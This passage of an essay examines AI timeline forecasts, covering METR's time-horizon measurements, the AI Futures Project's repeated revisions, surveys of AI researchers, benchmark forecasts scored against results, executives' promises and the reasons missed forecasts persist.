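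The measured horizon depends most on the choice of tasks. METR keeps most of its tasks private so that developers cannot train on them. Opus 4.6's horizon falls to 7 hours 11 minutes when only the private tasks are counted, mainly because it did so well on a handful of public research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks. According to *How to game the METR plot*, only 14 tasks were in the range of one to four hours, where the best models of 2025 were competing. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. It thinks that most of the longest tasks probably take less time than it has assumed, which would mean that its estimates of the best models' horizons are too high.

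When METR enlarged its task set in January, the estimated doubling time since 2023 for the length of tasks AI can complete fell from 165 days to 131, although the models were largely the same. That change alone makes the forecast date for AI completing tasks that take a person a working month more than four months earlier.

By May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. No task in the set took longer than 30 hours, so METR could not have confirmed that a model had reached a 167-hour horizon. In November it published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR had added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable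 Tasks* (2026). Horizons were still growing exponentially on work that a program can check, but models did worse on work that called for judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, for example, its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project adds assumptions about how AI speeds up its own development, and separates milestones that news reports often run together:

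- An **automated coder** exists when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.
- A **superhuman AI researcher** (SAR) would do the same for the company's researchers.
- A **top-expert-dominating AI** is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks.

The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model depends on an assumption about the horizon an automated coder must have. It converts that horizon into an amount of effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) and projects when developers will have that much.

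The forecaster also has to choose the shape of the trend. If every doubling takes four months, seven doublings take 28 months. If the first takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, seven take 21 months, and after 40 months the horizon becomes infinite, meaning that the AI can handle a task of any length. The forecast date of the automated coder depends heavily on this choice. METR found that an exponential fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than a curve that reaches infinity in a finite time. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that there are too few measurements to tell which shape is right.

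The next step is to account for feedback. AI tools help programmers long before they replace them, and the group calls this help coding uplift. Suppose that three more doublings would take four months each without any help, but that AI makes development 1.2 times as fast during the first, 1.5 times as fast during the second and twice as fast during the third. The three then take 8 months instead of 12. A doubling time measured in 2026 already includes the help AI was giving in 2026, so speeding it up again by the same amount would count that help twice.

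Once AI automates coding, the remaining human contribution is what the group calls research taste, or skill at choosing experiments and directions. As AI gets better at this too, it speeds up AI research, which improves it further. How fast AI progresses after the automated coder arrives depends heavily on how much research taste it gains with each doubling of effective compute, and METR's coding tasks provide little evidence about that.

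### Four revisions in nineteen months

The group published its scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. By then its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, already had a median of 2028 for the rapid acceleration it describes. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the rest of the team had later medians, but the group kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's single most likely year. The forecasts since then concern different milestones, so they do not form a single series.

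| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2025–26 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | Less help expected from AI before full automation |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster doubling; shorter horizon required |
| August 2026 | SAR | End of 2028 | About 2030 | Data on uplift and revenue added |
| November 2026 | SAR | 2027 | 2027 | METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic |

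The group's early record was good. In April 2025 it suggested that the horizon was doubling faster than every seven months. A few days later, OpenAI's newest models matched the faster trend, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Futures*, whose author had been helping with the group's blog.

The AI Futures Project listed the inputs to its April 2026 revision, so the effect of each can be roughly estimated. Kokotajlo shortened the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened it to 4.5, because of METR's new task set and several new models. Kokotajlo was also impressed by Opus 4.6, and cut his estimate of the 80% horizon that an automated coder needs from three years to one. Starting from an 80% horizon of one hour, the simple formula gives a wait of 69 months with the old inputs. Kokotajlo's shorter doubling time reduces the wait to 50 months, and his lower requirement then reduces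 it to 44. The change in doubling time therefore had about three times the effect of the change in the requirement, although cutting three years to one seems like the larger change.

Forty-four months from February 2026 is October 2029, but Kokotajlo said mid-2028. Most of the difference must come from the rest of his model, including its accelerating trend and feedback. METR's data support those parts least.

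The August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), moved the dates only slightly earlier. The forecasters said they felt somewhat more confident because they had better evidence and a better model. Three months later, they were surprised by how fast AI was progressing.

### Grading AI 2027

The group also graded its scenario and concluded that events were moving at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, an event predicted for two years after publication would happen after 37 months, in about May 2028.

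That 65% combines very different measures. A critic at Second Thoughts noted that uplift, by the group's own estimate, had reached only 17% of the scenario's prediction. Most of the 65% came from benchmark scores, data centre construction and other measures with no direct connection to what AI does in the world. Revenue at the leading companies stood at 80% of the prediction, though one of the scenario's authors replied that revenue had since passed the predicted level.

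The weak score on uplift mattered most because the scenario depends on AI speeding up AI research. In November, Lifland and colleagues reversed their assessment, calculating from METR's estimate that the speed-up due to AI was now five months ahead of the scenario. Probably AI's contribution grew a lot within a year and the two assessments also measured somewhat different things. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs seem to explain much of the acceleration. If they are right, the feedback from AI to AI research is weaker than the November forecast assumes.

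### The November calculation

Lifland and colleagues made forecasts using several methods, most of which gave dates in 2027. Extending the recent growth of AI's research taste in a straight line gives July or September 2027 for SAR. Extending the shares of research tasks that Anthropic says it has automated gives late 2027. Relating uplift to points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score for AI models, gives July or December 2027. Researchers' own reports of how much AI multiplies their work give mid-2028, though Lifland and colleagues think such reports may be too optimistic.

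The agreement between these results is less impressive than it seems, because the methods share inputs. Two of them use the researchers' self-reports, and the straight-line calculation takes its pace from METR's estimate.

The earliest date, February 2027, is also based on METR's estimate. The forecasters ran their own model many times and kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. Few runs had predicted a speed-up that large, and a run can match that one observation without describing the process correctly. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, the date moved later. They looked for what had gone wrong in the model but reached no strong conclusion, so February 2027 deserves less weight than the simpler extrapolations.

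Zvi complains more bluntly that many people were making changes they should have made months earlier. The AI companies had been describing their faster pace all along.

Other forecasters changed direction too. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, moved his dates somewhat later in August 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5 and the very fast progress he had thought possible that year had not appeared. METR had measured GPT-5's horizon at 138 minutes. Anyone who moved a date later because of that figure relied on a number that METR soon raised by 55%, to 214 minutes, using its enlarged task set. For 2026 Greenblatt expected a speed-up of just 1.15 to 1.3 times, according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, which now looks too low.

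### What happens on real research tasks

The author and investor Ramez Naam thinks forecasters have extended the wrong trend. In September 2026, OpenAI published monthly figures on how often its AI agents completed real research tasks of various lengths inside the company. It updated them in November using a new method and more months of data. Google DeepMind published a similar chart for a single period. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses these figures to calculate an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

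Naam compares the horizons in office work with those expected from the models' scores on the Epoch index, where a gain of about five points has corresponded to a doubling of METR's 80% horizon. The expected horizon is 33 times the office horizon for OpenAI and 41 times for Google. OpenAI's expected horizon is nearly nine hours, while its office horizon is a quarter of an hour. The gap would be wider if Naam had not raised OpenAI's office figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools.

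OpenAI's published percentages allow a rough check. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that agents finished 46% of tasks estimated at two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Fitting METR's curve to each month's pair of figures, with each band represented by its geometric midpoint, gives these horizons:

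| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 16 minutes match Naam's figure, though partly by luck, since he made adjustments and this fit does not. Each curve is fitted to only two points, and the 80% horizons lie far below the shortest tasks in the fit. Still, the table suggests that the argument is about the difference between the two success rates. The horizon on real work grew almost as fast as METR's at 50% success but hardly grew at 80%. Over time, agents could finish longer tasks some of the time, but they did not become much more dependable on short ones. Researchers may also have given the agents harder work as they improved, which would hold the success rate down.

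A constant gap between the benchmark and real work changes a forecast less than slow growth does. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if horizons double every four months, real work lags the benchmark by about 20 months. An 80% horizon of a working month would then be 37 months away instead of 17. If horizons doubled every 8 months, the wait would be 74 months, and if they doubled every 19 months, it would be almost 15 years. Seven months of data can't support a forecast that long, but they are enough to show why Naam's claim about growth is more important than his factor of 33. Google's chart covers only one period, so it can't be used to measure growth.

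Forecasters have several answers to this. METR has always said that its times are those of people new to the task, and Naam accepts that an expert who knows the work might be up to ten times faster. A full factor of ten would leave only about a threefold gap to explain. Naam also acknowledges that *AI 2027* had warned of a large difference between benchmark and real-world times. The same group's November forecast relies mainly on estimates of how fast AI is improving, so a shorter horizon on office work would not by itself overturn it.

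Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, which appeared before Naam's article, put the gap for typical tasks inside AI companies at a factor of only two or three, and not growing quickly. OpenAI's figures are hard to reconcile with that. The fitted 50% horizon for March is 51 minutes, about a fourteenth of what METR had measured for Opus 4.6, although Opus 4.6 is a different company's model. But Redwood also found that on software tasks whose results are easy and inexpensive to check, AI's 50% horizon was around 20 times longer than on METR's tasks. Redwood had expected a factor of about four.

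No single horizon describes all of this work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing the software that serves its models to users. When a result is easy to check, an agent can try again until it passes, but retrying doesn't help with tasks it always fails. GPT-5 always failed a third of the tasks near its horizon, so even unlimited attempts and perfect checking couldn't raise its success rate there above about 67%. A superhuman AI researcher would also have to choose the right research directions. Nobody can check such a choice quickly, and METR's original tasks did not test it.

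## How forecasts have scored against events

Nobody can check a forecast of a superhuman AI researcher until its date arrives, but people have been predicting dates for human-level AI since 1950, and some of those dates are long past. In *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) studied a collection of 257 predictions about AI that researchers at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had found in the literature. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI.

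### Ninety-five dates

Armstrong reduced each forecast to a single year. He used the year by which the forecaster called the event 50% likely, or the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range. If a forecast covered only a weaker or stronger kind of AI, he used its date unchanged. These rules are rough. Muehlhauser found a 1977 article in which the AI pioneer John McCarthy guessed "five to 500 years". The midpoint rule would turn that into a forecast of 252 years, which McCarthy surely didn't mean.

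Of the 62 dates from experts, 21 (34%) were 16 to 25 years away at the time, as were 13 of the 33 (39%) from journalists, writers and other non-experts. The 15 forecasts that had already failed by 2012 followed much the same pattern. One popular explanation is that forecasters choose dates about twenty years away because these make their work sound important but can't embarrass them before they retire. Another is that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. This second idea failed when Armstrong and Sotala tested it on 55 forecasts for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, because only 12 put AI within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

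Forecasts that keep putting AI the same number of years away aren't necessarily biased. Someone who thinks that AI has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year, and who learns nothing new, should always put the median about 20 years away. The disagreement among experts is stronger evidence that the forecasts are unreliable. Their predicted dates were often fifty years apart, so many of them must be badly wrong whatever happens.

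The collection also contains fewer independent opinions than its size suggests. Muehlhauser sorted 65 forecasts made by individuals and found that 46 of them, about 70%, came from three groups. Five were by the earliest AI scientists, 18 were by a tight-knit set of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, and 23 came from interviews that Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. MIRI had created the website that published most of those interviews, and one of MIRI's founders belonged to the futurist set. The people who built the collection probably gathered what was easiest for them to find, and searchers from another social circle might have found forecasts with different dates. The twenty-year habit may therefore belong to a few networks of acquaintances rather than to forecasters in general. Even so, nothing in the collection suggests that the experts knew more than anyone else.

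### Surveys of AI researchers

A survey fixes the questions in advance and doesn't depend on who happened to publish a forecast. In 2016 AI Impacts asked 352 researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestselling novel. Alexander (2023), in *Through a Glass Darkly*, graded the answers and found six median dates too early and six too late. Only one outcome fell outside the researchers' 90% range. They had been nearly sure that AI would beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds by the time of Alexander's review, and it had not. They had predicted that AI would write a good high-school history essay in 2023, which Alexander judged exactly right.

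AI Impacts repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with mostly new respondents. Alexander counted nine milestones that came sooner than the median date and none that came later. Every median date was 2024 or later, so anyone grading the survey in 2023 could only find forecasts that were too late. The size of the errors is better evidence, because the researchers had given eight of the nine milestones less than a 10% chance of arriving so soon. With well-judged probabilities, that should happen to about three milestones in 32. The errors were not independent, however, because ChatGPT alone met five of the nine. It came out three months after the survey closed, and the researchers had expected those five to take between four and ten years. Three of the nine had happened before AI Impacts sent out the questions. An AI had beaten top poker players in 2019, for example, but the median respondent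 in 2022 expected this in 2027.

Alexander suspects that respondents pick a number of years that sounds reasonable and then repeat it. Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for the typical milestone moved three years later, half the six-year shift expected if respondents had simply repeated the same number. Respondents in 2016 correctly expected the history essay milestone in about seven years, but those in 2022 expected it to take another three years, which was too long.

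The surveys' date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) has moved earlier each time, from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in December 2024. Nobody can score these dates yet, but the consistent direction is a bad sign. If forecasters are using all the evidence they have, nobody should be able to predict which way they will move next. The samples changed between rounds, however. Portfolio reports that for the latest one AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues in 2023, and analysed 1,580 replies. Researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at such venues.

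One forecast from December 2024 already looks far too late. The median respondent expected AI to solve an open mathematical problem of the Millennium Prize kind in about 2054, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which are famous questions that each carry a $1 million prize. The problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. Nobody has formally validated the proof, which could take several years, and until then the forecast can't be marked wrong. Todd adds that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems, but that count also comes from OpenAI.

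Hardly anyone else expected this. Todd himself gave a 7% chance by December 2027. In August and September 2025, LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts an easier version of the question, in which AI need only "substantially assist" in a solution. The median expert gave that a 60% chance by 2040 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*).

### Forecasting the benchmarks

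That question comes from LEAP, a panel through which the Forecasting Research Institute regularly questions AI scientists, economists, people in industry, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. Some of the panel's shorter-term forecasts can already be compared with results.

| Benchmark | Date of forecast | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), difficult programming problems | Nov–Dec 2025 | Median expert: 14% in 2026, 33% by end of 2030 | At least 33% soon after the survey closed |
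| METR's 80% time horizon | Apr–May 2026 | End of 2026: experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May 2026 |
| FrontierMath, research-level mathematics | From Aug 2025 | Todd, higher than most of the panel: 32% at end of 2026 | 40% at end of 2025, 94% by Sept 2026 |

The programming result is the most striking because one new model, GPT-5.2, matched the experts' forecast for 2030. But a reader of Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* pointed out that the hard set had only 15 problems. The 14% forecast therefore amounts to about two problems, and GPT-5.2's score to five. Before GPT-5.2, four models had each solved one problem, for a total of three different problems. Todd gives a higher score of 53% for the end of 2025, which would be eight problems. By either score, the forecast for 2030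 was much too late, although this conclusion depends on a handful of problems.

FrontierMath has a different weakness. Epoch AI, which maintains the benchmark, reports in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) that in June 2026 it addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Some of the rise from 40% to 94% may therefore come from the repair, since a model can lose marks for a correct answer to a faulty problem. Todd's forecast was still too low, because the score at the end of 2025 was already above his figure for the end of 2026.

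The time horizon measured in May was still slightly short of the experts' and superforecasters' medians, with more than seven months to go. The median expert did not expect an 80% horizon of eight hours until 2030. Going from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours in 2030 means one doubling every two and a half to three years, while the slowest of METR's January estimates is one every six and a half months. At that slowest rate, the horizon would grow from the May result to eight hours by early February 2027. The experts must have expected progress to slow sharply, unless they answered the two questions without comparing them.

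Todd gives two reasons why his forecasts were low. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought of benchmark scores as rising by a fixed number of points each year. When scores are low, steady progress is closer to multiplying the score by a constant factor, so a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%.

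A more enthusiastic group did better. The AI Digest, which publishes explainers on AI, asked its followers to forecast AI progress by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their answers with events. The 421 respondents chose to take part, most were fairly junior, and half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Level when asked | Median forecast | Result |
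|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research problems (human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
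| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The FrontierMath forecast was nearly perfect partly because some respondents answered after OpenAI's o3 model had raised the record to 24%. Still, the respondents expected a higher score for the end of 2025 than Todd later expected for the end of 2026. They were also too optimistic about SWE-bench, so they were not just guessing high and getting lucky.

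In the survey, respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later, or if anything slightly worse, so the results don't suggest that people with early AGI dates understand AI better. Two people can agree on next year's benchmark scores and still disagree by decades about AGI if only one of them thinks the benchmarks measure progress toward it.

Todd ranks superforecasters and the public as the most pessimistic groups and AI experts as somewhat better, but this doesn't hold on every question. Superforecasters predicted 2028 for the eight-hour horizon, while the experts predicted 2030. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a larger test, in which the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 169 people in 2022 and later scored them on 38 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. Superforecasters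 and subject experts did about equally well overall.

### What executives promised

Company leaders were the only group Todd found too optimistic, and their error was slight. He suggests that when they said something would happen in six months, a listener should have expected it in six to 18 months.

Dario Amodei said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of the code within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it within twelve. Under Todd's rule, the first deadline moves from September 2025 to as late as September 2026. Amodei was wrong by his own deadline if he meant all the world's code, but if he meant code at companies like Anthropic, only those companies can measure the share that AI writes.

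In April 2024 Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and the AI company xAI, said that AI smarter than the smartest human would probably arrive the next year, or within two. Two years later, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when AGI would arrive, using a lower standard than Musk's. The median expert said 2050, assuming it arrives this century. Musk's forecast was too early by his own dates, but under Todd's rule he would have until 2030.

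Forecasts about driverless cars have a longer record. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has kept a list of 20 that major executives had made by 2017. Brooks (2026) reports in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that 18 of them had reached their target dates by the end of 2025 and none had come true. On 23 April 2019 Musk said that Tesla would have "one million robo-taxis" on the road in 2020. Brooks (2021) notes in *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01* that there were none at the end of that year. Musk had meanwhile forecast full autonomy for 2020 and then for 2021.

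Todd's rule fails badly here, because it implies that Musk's million taxis would have arrived by about the spring of 2024. Tesla started a service in Austin in 2025 with 30 cars and an employee in the front seat of each. In October 2025 Musk said the fleet would grow to 500 by the end of the year, but in November he spoke of doubling it to 60.

These cases limit Todd's rule more than they refute it, because he was judging the past 18 months of AI, not the car industry. A developer can offer a new language model to all its customers at once, while a taxi company needs vehicles, permits and staff in every city. But Todd derived the rule from the same 18 months it describes, so a fair test would use only promises that company leaders make from now on and that include a date. Sam Altman's remark that ten-person companies worth a billion dollars would appear "pretty soon" gives no date, so it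 can't be proved wrong whatever multiplier is applied.

### Larger scores, small effects on the economy

Forecasts about AI's effects have been both too low and too high. The AI Digest's respondents expected about half the revenue that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI actually reached, and more than three times as much public concern as pollsters found. An outdated starting figure explains only part of the revenue error. Epoch AI calculates that even tripling the correct figure would have given $19.2 billion, while actual revenue was $30.4 billion. Superforecasters also underestimated revenue the following year, expecting OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. Todd reports that the two companies had reached $100 billion by July.

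Use of AI at work also grew a little faster than expected. Most of the LEAP panel thought that people would do 4% of work tasks with AI's help by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and he says none has appeared.

These results are compatible. A hundred billion dollars is about 0.3% of what the US economy produces in a year, so AI companies can grow very quickly before their growth is visible in national statistics. Effects may also show up first in particular jobs. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about hiring in late 2025. At that time, people with up to a year's experience made up 7% of new hires at the 15 largest technology companies, down from 15% in 2023. Some panelists blamed AI, and others blamed the wider economy.

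So far, the most accurate forecast would have been very fast progress on benchmarks and little change in the economy. It is not yet clear from the record whether the economic effects are just slow to arrive or whether benchmark scores overstate how useful the systems are.

### A sceptic's scorecard

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050. He thought most people at the time were far too excited about these technologies. After eight years he judged that his own predictions had held up well but were "a little too optimistic". For instance, he had expected that some city might ban human drivers from a large area by 2031, and he now thinks there is a serious risk that this won't happen.

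Most of Brooks's predictions say that something will happen "no earlier than" (NET) a given year. Such a forecast is correct if the event comes in that year, fifty years later or never, so it can't be marked wrong for being too early. Brooks said that electric cars would reach 30% of US sales no earlier than 2027. In 2025 they were under 8.5%. He counts the prediction as correct but admits that it was probably wildly optimistic. His record is good evidence that other people's dates for robots and cars were too early, but weaker evidence that he can pick the right year.

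Language models are a better test, and his record on them is mixed. He predicted that the next big thing in AI after deep learning would win general acceptance between 2023 and 2027, and that researchers had already written the key paper. He counts language models as that next big thing, which makes both parts correct, but he says he had no idea they would be it. At the start of 2021 he classed GPT-3, the direct ancestor of ChatGPT, among the year's "overhyped stupidities".

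Brooks's clearest miss is probably his prediction that a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points would not operate in a major US city before 2032. By the start of 2025 he had conceded that Waymo, Google's taxi company, ran something that "looks and feels like this" in San Francisco. He marks the prediction as undecided because remote staff help the cars when they get stuck. His objection has some merit, since during a power cut in December 2025 Waymo's cars blocked intersections while they waited for people to confirm what to do at dark traffic lights. But Waymo's passengers do travel in cars with no driver, which is what many people who forecast driverless taxis meant.

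Whoever scores a forecast also decides how strictly to score it. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) gives final verdicts on seven predictions before their dates. One is that driverless taxis will not reach 50 large US cities before 2028. To his credit, Brooks made that prediction harder to get right by agreeing to count Waymo's service, which Waymo expected to be in ten cities by the end of 2026.

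Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, reports in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026* that, by his own count, 16 of his 17 "high confidence" predictions for 2025 came true. That list may not include everything he said that year. Todd notes that in July 2025, when Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, forecast AI's advance in mathematics, Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

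### What nobody can score yet

People who write forecasting questions tend to choose benchmarks that are hard but on which AI is already improving, rather than ones where it has scored zero for years or that it has already mastered. Forecasts on these questions are therefore more likely to prove too late than forecasts about a random sample of human skills would be. The 2016 survey has less of this bias because AI Impacts fixed its list of skills before anyone knew which would improve. In 2023, AI had still not mastered some of those skills, including laundry and Angry Birds.

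A forecast can also become impossible to score. The AI Digest asked whether OpenAI would raise its official rating of the risk from AI persuasion, and the median forecast was a 40% chance. OpenAI then dropped persuasion from its risk framework, which left no rating to check the forecast against.

Other questions are settled by the panelists' own opinions. LEAP asked what share of its panelists would say in 2030 that events matched a "rapid progress" scenario, and the average expert said 23%. The institute first reported this as a 23% chance that the scenario would happen, then corrected it after criticism, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*. The panel's date for AGI also depends on what most panelists will say, and a future panel could declare AGI earlier or later than it actually arrives.

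Most of the dates forecast for AGI have not arrived yet, and accurate short-term forecasts don't show that those dates are right. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* treats the link between short-run and medium-run accuracy as an open question. The tournament's questions for 2030 should provide the first real evidence, because the institute can then check whether the people who forecast well over three years also did well over eight.

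## Why a mistaken forecast persists

When a predicted year passes without the predicted event, the forecaster sometimes has good reason to keep the claim, because the forecast also allowed for later years.

### What a missed date should change

Suppose someone gives a new paradigm a 50% chance of succeeding within ten years, spread evenly at 5% per year. Success in the last five years then has a 25% chance, and no success within the ten years has a 50% chance. If the first five years pass without success, the chance that the paradigm will succeed in time is 25 out of 75, or one third. After *n* years without success, it is (10 − *n*)/(20 − *n*).

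| Years without success | Chance of success by the end of year ten | Chance of success in the coming year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% |
| 2 | 44% | 5.6% |
| 5 | 33% | 6.7% |
| 8 | 17% | 8.3% |

The last column rises while the middle one falls. After eight years, this forecaster can truthfully say that success in the coming year is more likely than ever, even though they have lost two thirds of their original confidence.

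A missed date is much stronger evidence against a narrow forecast than against a broad one. If someone puts the whole 50% on the first two years, none of it remains once those years pass without transformative AI, while the broad forecast only drops to 44%.

Even the broad forecast expires after ten years. The forecaster may still think that the paradigm will work eventually, since "not in that time" always included the possibility of later success. But someone who now gives it a 50% chance of working in the next ten years has ignored everything that happened in the previous ten.

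A forecaster who gives transformative AI the same chance of arriving each year can keep the expected date the same number of years away only if they are sure of that chance. Suppose they think it is equally likely to be 10% or 1%. After ten years without transformative AI, they should give the 10% rate a probability of only 28%, and their estimate for the coming year should fall from 5.5% to 3.5%.

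Most public forecasts give a single year without a range around it, so when that year passes, nobody can tell how much the forecaster should have changed their mind.

### Moving the date

Elon Musk forecast that Tesla's cars would be fully autonomous in 2020, and later changed only the year, to 2021. Listeners cannot tell from a new date which step of the reasoning failed, and unless they learn that, they have no more reason to believe the second date than the first.

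Internet of Bugs' *Doomer-Described Artificial SuperIntelligence is an Anti-Science Pseudo-Religion* accuses the AI Futures Project of making predictions that no evidence can affect. However wrong the project's members are, it says, "they just move the timeline and insist that they're still correct". Its example is Daniel Kokotajlo's remark that his dates were later than 2027 when the group published *AI 2027* and had since moved slightly later.

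The group's revisions contradict the critic's claim about evidence. In December 2025 it moved its dates later, and in April 2026 new measurements led it to move them earlier. Kokotajlo's remark was also true, since his median had been 2028. The critic would have a better case against the title, *AI 2027*, which leaves most readers with one year in mind, even though 2027 was only Kokotajlo's most likely year.

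### Redefining the milestone

A forecaster can also keep the date and change the event, and with AGI this can happen unintentionally. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian account of a report in the *Guardian*, quotes Henry Papadatos, who runs the French organisation SaferAI. He says the term made sense when AGI was far off and AI systems only played chess or Go, but means less now that systems are fairly general. If someone predicted "AGI by 2027" without defining it, they can now claim success under a loose definition, while a critic can call the same forecast a failure under a strict one.

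In April 2026, Kokotajlo openly cut the 80% time horizon required for an automated coder from three years to one. The milestone itself stayed the same; the horizon was a measurable proxy for it, and three years had been a rough guess. But he made the cut after Claude Opus 4.6's performance impressed him, and he had not said beforehand what would make him lower or raise the requirement.

By August the group doubted the stand-in. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does. The group now prefers to start from coding uplift, the speed-up AI gives software engineers. It subtracts 1 from the uplift, so that no help counts as zero, estimates how fast the remainder doubles and extends that trend. For example, if uplift were 1.5 and an automated coder needed 5, the remainder would have to grow from 0.5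 to 4, which takes three doublings.

This is probably a better method, but it makes the forecasts harder to compare. Between April and August the group changed its evidence, its method and the milestone it put first, so a reader who looks only at the forecast dates cannot tell which change moved them.

### Repeating an old forecast

In January 2026 several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had delayed his forecast by years. He had delayed it, but by less than they reported. According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the *Guardian*, the *Independent*, the *Washington Post* and the *Daily Mirror* compared the group's old most likely year with its new median. By that comparison, a forecaster whose most likely year is 2028 and whose median is 2030 would seem to have delayed their forecast by two years, even if they had not changed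 it. The newspapers also mistook the default dates on the group's website for Kokotajlo's, but those dates came from the later estimates of his colleague Eli Lifland.

The group accepted some of the blame in the same post, saying it had not shown its old medians or its new most likely year very prominently. It also changed the website to show Kokotajlo's estimates first.

The story continued to circulate after the correction. On 12 October 2026, Voss (2026) wrote in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* that Kokotajlo had moved his AGI forecast from 2027 to 2034. Antena 3's version gave 2027 as the most likely year for fully autonomous programming and 2034 as the new date for superintelligence. Voss called both milestones "AGI" and so treated the seven years between them as a delay. By the time of Voss's article, Kokotajlo had twice moved his dates earlier, and in August he had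 put his median for a superhuman AI researcher at the end of 2028.

The supporting evidence in the article was old too. Voss cites a survey from March 2025 in which 76% of 475 AI researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. The article also cites a 2024 remark by François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, that the focus on language models had set AGI back by five to ten years. Both opinions predate the models of 2026 and so could not reflect them.

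In this case the outdated forecast was later than the current one. The opposite happened to Marvin Minsky, who supposedly promised general intelligence within eight years. He denied it, but people have kept repeating the claim for half a century.

### "The AI Timelines Scam"

Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, argued in her 2019 essay "The AI Timelines Scam" that the AI field had built up several defences against correction. Her first example was an unnamed AI organisation that expected AGI within about twenty years but kept many of its reasons secret because they might help someone build AGI sooner. A colleague told her this was "a really good lie" because nobody could disprove it, and she found his reaction refreshing.

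Keeping the reasons for a forecast secret protects it from correction. Outsiders cannot check the reasons beforehand or find out which one was wrong if the date passes. An organisation with bad reasons could make the same statement as one with good reasons, so the statement should hardly change a listener's mind.

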